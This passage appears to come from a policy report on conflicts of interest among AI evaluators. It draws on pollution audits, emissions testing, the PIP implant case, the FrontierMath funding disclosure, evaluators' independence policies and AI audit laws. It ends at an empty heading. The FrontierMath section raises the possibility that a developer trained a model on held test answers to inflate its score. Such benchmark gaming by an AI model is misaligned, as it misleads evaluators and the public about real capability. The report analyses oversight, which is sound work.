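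The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. An audit team could examine at most fifteen factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, and the factories had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

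The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of the 473 small and medium-sized factories subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose these factories at random, and the rest stayed under the old rules as a control group. The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the reformed group, instead of letting the factory choose and pay its own. Each auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Technicians from engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, by visiting unannounced and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges weren't allowed to audit such factories themselves, so they had no reason to discredit a competitor or win over a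 future client.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so one auditor could earn more for accuracy only if another earned less.

Near the end of the second year, the same technicians re-checked a sample of factories in the control group, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the technicians found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspicious.

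| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the reformed rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5 in 100. The table's second row suggests that some auditors still slightly misreported their numbers, but the regulator could now learn a good deal from their reports.

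Duflo and colleagues could test whether the reform worked simply by attracting more honest auditors, because some audit firms, fifteen of them in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as compliant when it worked for a factory in the reformed group. This is evidence against relying on auditors' good character to resolve a conflict of interest.

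The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and among the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme cases. A few very dirty control factories account for part of the average difference, which falls to 0.11–0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

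Accurate reports could change behaviour only because the regulator had enforcement powers and used them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the sample.

### Why nobody knows which part worked

The experiment tested the reform as a package and measured only its combined effect, so it can't be cited as evidence for central payment or random assignment alone. To separate the effects of the four parts, the researchers would have had to test every combination of them. That would have meant sixteen groups of about thirty factories each, too few to detect any but enormous effects.

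Each part may also depend on the others. If a factory pays a higher fee but still chooses its auditor, the auditor can keep the extra money and continue to please the factory. If technicians re-check the readings but factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid too little, they can't afford to take the measurements, and without re-checks a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

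There is some weaker evidence about individual parts of the reform. In the reformed group, the pollution that auditors reported had been falling as factories cleaned up, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. The control group had no such jump. Auditors of control factories also became more accurate after a technician had recently re-checked one of their other clients. Both findings suggest that checking auditors' work matters a good deal by itself, but neither comes from random assignment, so something else could have changed at the same time.

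The experiment also did not settle who would pay for a permanent system, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. A permanent pool would need a tax or a levy on the factories. The factories would probably lobby to keep the charge low, and if they succeeded, auditors might go back to skipping measurements.

The re-checks in the Gujarat design would also be harder to apply to AI. A technician can put a probe into the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading. A second AI evaluator would need the same model version, tools and amount of computing, and might still interpret the result differently. With so few frontier evaluators, it would also be hard to find re-checkers who weren't competing for the same work.

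### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York choose their own inspectors, and the state had already adopted two measures similar to parts of the Gujarat reform. It fixed the price of an emissions test, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and it inspected the garages that did the testing. The garages still competed for customers, but not on price.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, enough to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. Most versions of the estimate control for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

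A garage that both inspects and repairs cars has a financial incentive to be lenient. Owners whose cars failed inspection were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the inspection fee is tiny compared with what a loyal customer spends on repairs, which was about $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee. An auditor that also hopes to sell consulting to the AI developer it audits has a similar incentive.

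Cars differ between neighbourhoods, so the researchers looked for signs that competition itself was raising pass rates. Some stations tested only the vehicles of a single owner, such as a police department or a utility, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when more stations were nearby. Competition also had little effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. New stations, which still had to build up a clientele, responded most strongly to competition.

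The effect was also larger where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before a test, but the computer then shows that some of the car's systems haven't completed their self-checks. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two systems unchecked, and newer cars with only one. More competition raised the pass rate significantly more among the older cars.

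This is a statistical association, and the researchers did not measure exhaust emissions. But Pierce and Snyder found supporting evidence in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*. When a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

In 2010, New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, with at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences. The state's experience therefore suggests that a fixed fee and occasional checks won't remove the client conflict as long as customers choose their inspector. It also strengthens the worry that licensing more AI auditors would help developers find a lenient one, although the evidence from credit ratings was mixed on this point.

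### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants carrying the CE mark, a declaration that a product meets EU rules. It had hired a German subsidiary of the inspection group TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state authorises to certify regulated products. The subsidiary approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times and certified the implants' design in 2004.

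In March 2010 French health inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a different silicone gel from the one it had declared. Criminal investigators established that it had done so since October 2002. Because the implants might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, health authorities advised women to have them removed. A criminal court convicted PIP's managers of fraud. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that the criminal courts also found that the certifier was one of PIP's victims. But a victim of fraud can still be negligent, and thousands of women sued the certifier for negligence.

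French courts disagreed for years about whether PIP's certifier was liable. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a commercial court in Toulon held in 2013 that the certifier and a sister company that had carried out checks at PIP were liable. They paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment in July 2015, ruling that both companies had met their obligations and committed no fault.

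The EU's Court of Justice then clarified the law in February 2017, in a case from Germany. It ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or examine the manufacturer's business records, but must take all the steps necessary to carry out its duties if there are signs that a product may not comply. TÜV Rheinland usually quotes the finding that there is no general duty, while the women's lawyers rely on the requirement to act when there are signs of a problem.

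France's highest civil court applied the second half in October 2018, when it held that the 2015 decision clearing the certifier lacked a legal basis and sent the case to Paris for a new hearing (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019). In February 2021, in a separate case with more than 8,000 parties, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV Rheinland at fault. The court described this as the first time an appeal court had recognised the company's liability (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). In May, the Paris court found the company partially liable but rejected many of the claims.

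PIP's purchase figures persuaded the Aix judges. They showed that the company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but hadn't falsified the figures for the approved one. The auditors said they had checked the purchasing department, so they could have seen the mismatch. The court concluded that the mismatch called for an unannounced visit, which would necessarily have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming.

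On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, upheld the findings of fault against both TÜV companies, agreeing that the notified body had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. But it quashed the order to compensate everyone with an implant from April 2001 onwards, because the Aix court had itself dated the fraud to late 2002 and the missed warning to November 2004. It left the appeal court in Lyon to decide what the companies owed and to whom.

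Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports another ruling, in which the Aix court awarded thirteen women an average of €16,555 each. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports a later award to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further decisions from 2024 holding that the certifier could be liable. In Germany, however, the highest civil court held that patients could not claim against the certifier on the theory that its contract with PIP also protected them (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020).

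The courts ruled on what the auditors failed to check. They did not find that the auditors had been lenient with PIP to keep its fees, and an auditor paid by the government could have made the same mistake. Being paid by PIP may have made TÜV Rheinland less willing to investigate, since a certifier that makes unannounced visits and questions invoices could lose the client to another notified body, but this is an inference from its incentives.

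The PIP case is more instructive about audit methods. The auditors reviewed many documents about the approved gel but did not compare two numbers that PIP had given them no reason to doubt. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare the computing power the developer used with the training runs it disclosed.

After the PIP scandal, the EU made unannounced audits of medical-device manufacturers compulsory. When the European Commission later proposed to loosen the rules, the TÜV-Verband, the association of TÜV companies, warned in a press release, *Medizinprodukte*, that largely abolishing these audits would endanger patients. It has also opposed exempting medical devices from the EU's AI Act. Its members earn money from such checks, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, had argued in court that it had no general duty to make unannounced visits. The association's warning still deserves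 to be taken seriously, because the Aix court found that an unannounced visit would have exposed PIP.

### Evidence on the two conflicts

The studies from Gujarat and New York are evidence about the client conflict only. In Gujarat the law required audits of the factories in both groups, so a desire to keep that law can't explain why auditors reported differently in one group. The auditors also reported too little pollution, and New York's garages reported too few dirty cars, whereas a campaign for more testing would encourage overreporting. Neither study therefore shows whether evaluators exaggerate dangers to win a mandate. PIP is also evidence about the client conflict, but much weaker, because it is a case of negligence in a market with that conflict.

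Only the lobbying campaigns are relevant to the mandate conflict, and they mostly concern advice rather than findings. The audit firms were more willing to defend an existing requirement than to demand a new one, and both they and the vehicle inspectors lost important fights. How much the industries stood to gain had little to do with the value of what they wanted. Auditing internal controls seems worth its cost for most large companies, while yearly inspections of older cars may save few lives. CITA's optimistic study of inspections is the clearest hint that an interest affected a finding, though honest researchers could have chosen the same method.

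## What evaluators disclose and whether disclosure works

AI evaluators rely on disclosure more than on any other safeguard, probably because it is easy and doesn't require anyone to give up a client. Disclosure leaves the conflict in place, unlike divestment, such as Dan Hendrycks's decision to give up his Gray Swan stake. It helps only if the people who rely on an evaluator learn the relevant facts and know what to do with them.

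### The FrontierMath episode

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished maths problems that could take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch updated the FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support. Until then, Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI was paying for the work.

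In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that this had been a mistake. Epoch's contract had forbidden it to reveal OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. It had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI lab was funding the work, and it hadn't said which lab. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six major contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access to the problems. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

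OpenAI's access probably mattered more than its money. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. A company that trains a model on a test's questions and answers can get a high score without making the model better at maths. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to do this, and nobody has shown that it broke that promise. Epoch was preparing another 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. A model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on those.

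When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. This is weak evidence of cheating, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors from the start about funding and data access, and it now describes OpenAI's rights alongside the benchmark. Good intentions would not have been enough in 2024 because the contract required secrecy, so an evaluator has to secure its right to disclose before it signs.

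### What METR, Apollo and AVERI promise

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Its full policy includes a practical test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). METR writes down every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how each person contributed, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but METR has to guess how the outsider would answer.

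Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, doubts that evaluators as a group would pass. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. METR bans donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier companies' employees, but the ban as worded doesn't mention former employees or investors, who may own as many shares.

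Apollo Research accepts payment from developers under terms meant to limit conflicts of interest. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for fair market pay, never accepts pay that depends on the outcome, and refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rule on grants and investments makes sense because a developer could use a large unrestricted grant to reward a friendly report without mentioning the report. Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. However, these rules don't remove the incentive to please a developer in the hope of another contract.

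AVERI publishes a list that names most of its donors but describes one group only as "several non-executive employees and alums of frontier AI companies". The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million. Brundage has said that no donor provides a majority, but one donor could still have given as much as $3.7 million. The Decoder also quoted him as saying that the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be their motive, since paying for scrutiny of their own employers seems unlikely to protect the companies' share prices. But readers can't tell which companies these donors work or used to work for, or how much they gave.

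| Question | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it take developers' money? | No, but it uses free tokens | Yes, generally at market rates | It lists no developer as a donor, but five AI companies have offered credits |
| Does it take donations from developers' employees? | No | Its published norms don't say | Yes, from non-executives |
| What happens if staff have a financial interest in a developer it evaluates? | It mitigates the conflict or discloses it | It recuses them | Its launch statement doesn't say |
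| Does it promise to tell legislators what it would gain from a proposal? | Not in its published summary | Not in its published norms | Not in its launch statement |

### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, the minimum standard that several evaluators wrote together, comes with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. On independence, AEF-1 requires that the developer not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers specific ties, such as shareholdings and second jobs.

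SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained how it follows the rest of it. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters and says in its report if its access was inadequate. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also reports whether it received funding for each assessment.

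Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the checklist for asking only whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

This gap has already appeared in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR evidently disclosed the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosure section. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts should also cover such talks, but a less careful evaluator could complete the checklist honestly and leave them out.

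AEF-1 also treats control by a competitor more leniently than control by the developer under evaluation. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't forbid Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But partial ownership by a competitor could give an evaluator a reason to be harsh, and a rule designed only to prevent leniency wouldn't address that.

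Bak-Coleman points to a stricter rule from American cardiologists' associations. Guideline panel members who have ties to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Committees that write AI standards could adopt the same rule, letting an evaluator explain why its kind of test is valuable but not vote on whether to require it.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that frontier companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. The letter gives no figure for "significant", so an evaluator that also sold monitoring software to a developer would have to judge whether those sales counted. The letter also calls for openness about the broader terms of an evaluation, which would rule out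 a secrecy clause like the one in Epoch's contract.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would leave too few experts. They therefore expect evaluators to rely heavily on disclosure and careful management of conflicts. They suggest that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as American audit firms must do in writing before accepting a client and every year afterwards.

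### Audit cards and the Canadian advice

Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a simpler format in *Audit Cards* (2025). Each evaluation report would come with a short summary of who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. The researchers found that most of the existing reports they examined left out important context, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model.

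A card would make missing information easier to notice. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed every attempt to build a computer virus, and the card shows that the developer chose the test, allowed two days for it and employs the evaluator's former research director. The result could still be correct, but a careful reader who knew this would want another test before relying on it.

Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives similar advice. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer, so that readers can consider possible bias and whether they need further independent testing. It also mentions evaluators' "interests in the evaluation", which could include the business they hope to gain from a new law, but it doesn't mention lobbying.

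### What evaluators have to tell legislators

All of these rules and proposals concern evaluations, and most address the client conflict. None expressly requires an evaluator to tell legislators that it would gain from a law it recommends. Apollo's norms come closest, because they commit it to communicating its research truthfully to governments and making policy proposals that are "justifiable" and grounded in evidence. But a proposal that meets these standards can still be very profitable for the evaluator. Apollo shares only some details of its internal policy, so it may have an unpublished rule requiring disclosure. It has also disclosed its interest voluntarily, for example when it proposed assessments of training runs.

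The gap matters because many legislators are new to the subject. In October 2026, Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

The US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in that subject. An evaluator's chief executive would have to disclose that role, but not what the interest is worth. The Senate, where a subcommittee heard Apollo and METR in September 2026, has no equivalent rule for all its committees.

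### What lobbying registers show

American federal law requires lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists to register once they pass certain thresholds. They must then report every quarter which bills they lobbied on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, who did the lobbying and roughly how much they earned or spent. They don't have to report whether the client supported a bill or what it expected to gain.

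An organisation can do a fair amount of lobbying without registering. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. If five employees each spent 15% of their time on lobbying, their combined time would equal three-quarters of a full-time job, but none of them would legally count as a lobbyist.

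The law also excludes testimony to a congressional committee, written answers to officials' questions, and articles or speeches addressed to the public. Research counts towards an organisation's reported spending only if the organisation did it for use in lobbying. An evaluator could therefore publish an alarming study, testify about it and answer a senator's follow-up questions without any of this appearing in the register. These are the main ways evaluators influence policy, although exempting them is reasonable because nobody should need to register as a lobbyist to answer a senator.

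California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report each quarter what they paid and which bills they lobbied on. Its legislature also publishes bill analyses that usually list supporters and opponents. A patient reader can combine the two and learn that an evaluator supported an audit bill and spent, say, $40,000 on lobbying that quarter. If the evaluator lobbied on several bills, neither source shows how much it spent on the audit bill. They also don't show how many new clients it expected to gain.

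Organisations in the EU's Transparency Register declare which EU laws they try to influence and how much they spend, within broad bands. Those that don't represent commercial interests, such as non-profit evaluators, must also list their main sources of funding. Registration isn't compulsory for everyone, but the Commission's top officials generally won't meet lobbyists who haven't registered. The register doesn't record what members of JTC 21 say while drafting AI standards, because the European standards organisations are private associations. An evaluator can therefore have a complete entry that omits its most valuable work, such as drafting a paragraph that specifies how companies must test their products.

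### When disclosure makes advice worse

An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore gives some reason to doubt that legislators would discount an evaluator's advice by the right amount, even if they knew everything about its interests. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), students guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for closer guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a few feet away. Each student also received a suggestion from an adviser, who could study the jar up close and knew its value to within a $10 range.

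Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24.16 | $18.14 |

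Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated by another $4.00 when the guessers knew about the conflict. Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the adviser's suggestion, compared with $3.35 below when they didn't know. But this extra caution of $2.67 was less than the extra exaggeration. Guessers earned the least, and advisers the most, when the conflict was disclosed.

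The researchers suggested that advisers may have inflated their advice because they expected the guessers to discount it. They also suggested that the warning may have made advisers feel morally permitted to exaggerate, since anyone who was still misled had only themselves to blame. By the same logic, an evaluator that wanted annual audits might declare its interest and then ask for quarterly ones.

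People who receive advice may not respond rationally to disclosure either. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would imply they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

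Experts may ignore disclosures. In a trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. Reviewers who saw the statements gave an average quality rating of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who saw the statements may have thought the conflicts didn't matter, or they may not have known how to adjust for them, which would probably be harder for a senator than for an expert reviewer.

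Other experiments are more encouraging. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people who received biased advice could punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and found that more of them avoided one if they would have to disclose it. The advisers in the jar experiment had no such choice. An AI evaluator often has one, since it can turn down a developer's investment rather than report it. It can't as easily avoid gaining from a mandate, because the gain comes from work it already does.

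The jar game also leaves out much of what happens in a legislature. Its advisers couldn't build a reputation, whereas evaluators often want a committee to invite them back, and a committee can ask other experts to check what evaluators tell it. The experiments therefore don't justify secrecy, but they do suggest that a disclosure should be specific enough to check and that the committee should receive it from someone other than the witness.

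### A sample disclosure

Suppose the chief executive of Ashdown Model Testing, an invented company, is about to testify for a bill that would require annual audits of ten developers. She could submit this statement.

> Ashdown earned $6 million last year, with $4.2 million from AI developers, $1.2 million from governments, and $600,000 from grants. Our largest clients, Company A and Company B, each paid us more than $1 million, and both would need audits under this bill. Our contract with Company A is up for renewal in March. All the grant money came from the Fenwick Foundation, whose founder owns shares in Company B. We don't yet sell the audits this bill would require, but we plan to offer them by the time it takes effect. We expect to win four to six of the ten audits each year, at about $500,000 each, which would add $2 million to $3 million to our yearly revenue. If the bill required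 audits every two years, we would expect about half as much. I own 5% of Ashdown.

The revenue figures show that 70% of Ashdown's income comes from the industry it examines. The committee can learn little about any one developer's influence from that alone, so the statement also names the largest clients. It gives the renewal date because the chief executive may be negotiating with Company A while she testifies. If a contract prevents her from naming clients, she could say how many of them the bill covers and give the names privately to the committee's staff.

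The line about the foundation's founder discloses a tie that a simple donor list would omit. Ashdown doesn't control its donor's investments and might not always know about them, but it can report what it knows.

Without the line on planned services, the chief executive could truthfully say that Ashdown doesn't sell compliance audits and leave the committee thinking that Ashdown has nothing to gain. Many evaluators probably don't yet sell the audits they stand to gain from, because the market for an audit often doesn't exist until a law requires it.

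The expected gain is the only part that puts a value on the mandate conflict. The comparison with audits every two years shows that yearly audits are worth an extra $1 million to $1.5 million a year to Ashdown, so the committee knows to get a second opinion on how often developers need them. A witness might be tempted to understate the gain, so if Ashdown has raised money from investors, the committee could ask what it told them about the size of the market, which a company seeking investment is tempted to overstate.

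A non-profit that expects little or no extra revenue should still complete the last line. It could say that the bill would give it a legal right to documents it now has to request, that it hopes for a seat on the oversight board, or that two foundations have discussed larger grants if the bill passes.

The committee's staff could send the statement to members a few days before the hearing. Members would then have time to ask a university researcher or government tester about the audit schedule, and wouldn't have to react to the disclosure in front of the chief executive.

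## What laws require of AI auditors

Evaluators have mostly written their own rules on conflicts of interest, but a few laws now restrict who may audit an AI system and on what terms. Illinois has the strictest such law for frontier developers among those in force or expected to take effect in the United States. The EU and New York City have older rules for other kinds of AI and for online platforms, which have already produced some results.

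### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act counts the computing that developers use for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its computing threshold, but not the computing used to run a finished model. Including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem that Brundage and colleagues saw in rules that count only initial training.

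The yearly audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. They must check whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, and be truthful in what it says about catastrophic risk.

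The auditor therefore has to check somewhat more than whether the developer kept its own promises. But Section 10 sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass.

The auditor's report must explain any material failures to comply, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the methods and information behind its conclusions. It must also list the staff who did the work, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they request the report, the Act again entitles them to a redacted version. The developer decides what to redact, for example to protect trade secrets, and must explain why. Officials may still find it hard to tell whether a redaction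 hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

### What counts as a financial interest

Illinois bans financial interests between developer and auditor and forbids developers from making the auditor's pay depend on the results. The audit report must also describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts that the staff involved have.

The Act doesn't define "financial interest", but it would clearly bar Meta from hiring Scale AI, which Meta almost half owns, and Anthropic from hiring Goodfire if Anthropic still holds the stake it bought in 2025. The ban covers only financial interests between the auditor and the company it audits, so Meta's competitors could hire Scale AI. If OpenAI hired METR, which uses free model credits from OpenAI, a court might treat the credits as a financial interest or as an ordinary part of giving an evaluator access.

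The most important uncertainty is probably whether auditors can also sell consulting to the developers they audit. Suppose a firm charges a developer $1 million for the audit and $4 million a year for advice on securing its models. The Act allows the audit fee as long as it doesn't depend on the result. The advice contract might count as a financial interest in the developer, but the Act never mentions consulting. If it doesn't count, the developer can reward a favorable audit by renewing the larger contract. Accounting firms have professional rules that restrict such work, and the Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" may bring some of those rules in, but a specialist AI evaluator could argue that rules written for accountants don't apply to it.

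The Act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, and it has no rule about lobbying. An organisation that campaigned for SB 315 may sell audits under it. The required disclosures cover the conflicts of individual staff, so they might not mention the campaign.

A developer that fails to get an independent audit risks a fine, but the Act sets no penalty for a careless or biased auditor. It also doesn't require auditors to be licensed, or require anyone to repeat their work, as the technicians did in Gujarat.

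### Who supported the Illinois audits

The opponents of the Illinois bill are easier to identify than the people who wanted its audit clause. Anthropic and OpenAI, which stayed out of the industry's campaign against the bill, would buy these audits, not sell them. Illinois asks people who take a position on a bill before a committee to file a witness slip with their name, whom they represent and their position. A slip can show that a would-be auditor supported a bill, but Illinois doesn't ask auditors to state on it what they hope to earn.

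The clause's wording is only weak evidence of who influenced it. The clause names no testing method and no certificate owned by a particular evaluator, and an accounting firm that has already worked with a frontier safety specialist could qualify. An evaluator drafting the clause for its own benefit would probably have written stricter requirements. But an accounting firm, or a campaigner who cared only about getting audits into law, might have chosen the same words.

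The Illinois law also limits when a developer may follow a federal law instead. The state must first find that the federal law meets several conditions, including a requirement for independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This makes it harder for developers to escape scrutiny by choosing a weaker law, and it also preserves demand for audits. Congress could still override the state law.

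### European rules on assessors

The EU's AI Act has much more detailed independence rules than Illinois, but they apply to notified bodies, which certify certain high-risk systems and don't audit frontier developers. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The rule on competitors prevents a body owned by one AI company from assessing a rival's product, a case that Illinois's rules don't cover.

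Article 31 also bars a notified body, its senior managers and its assessors from helping to design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems. They may not do anything that might compromise their independent judgement, and this applies in particular to consulting. So a firm that advised a company on building its medical software couldn't certify that software.

The same article requires notified bodies to take part in European standards organisations, directly or through representatives, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards. Notified bodies need to understand a standard to apply it, but EU law thereby encourages them to join the committees that decide how much they have to check.

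For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have "adequately qualified" independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep their information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. These conditions cover competence and security, but the code has nothing like Article 31's limits on consulting.

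A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it looks early for a qualified evaluator and finds none, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer some reason to define "qualified" narrowly. Evaluators also have an interest in the definition, since only those who meet it can expect this work.

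Much therefore depends on how the European AI Office, which METR already advises, interprets the word. The office can also evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to set out how it will select them.

The Act requires these experts to be independent of AI developers, but not of companies that sell evaluations. It does require members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to declare their interests publicly. If a panel member owned shares in a testing company, a complete declaration would reveal it, and officials could consider this when that member recommended more testing. This is one of the few rules that could expose a mandate conflict, although the EU wrote it with AI developers in mind.

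### New York City's hiring audits

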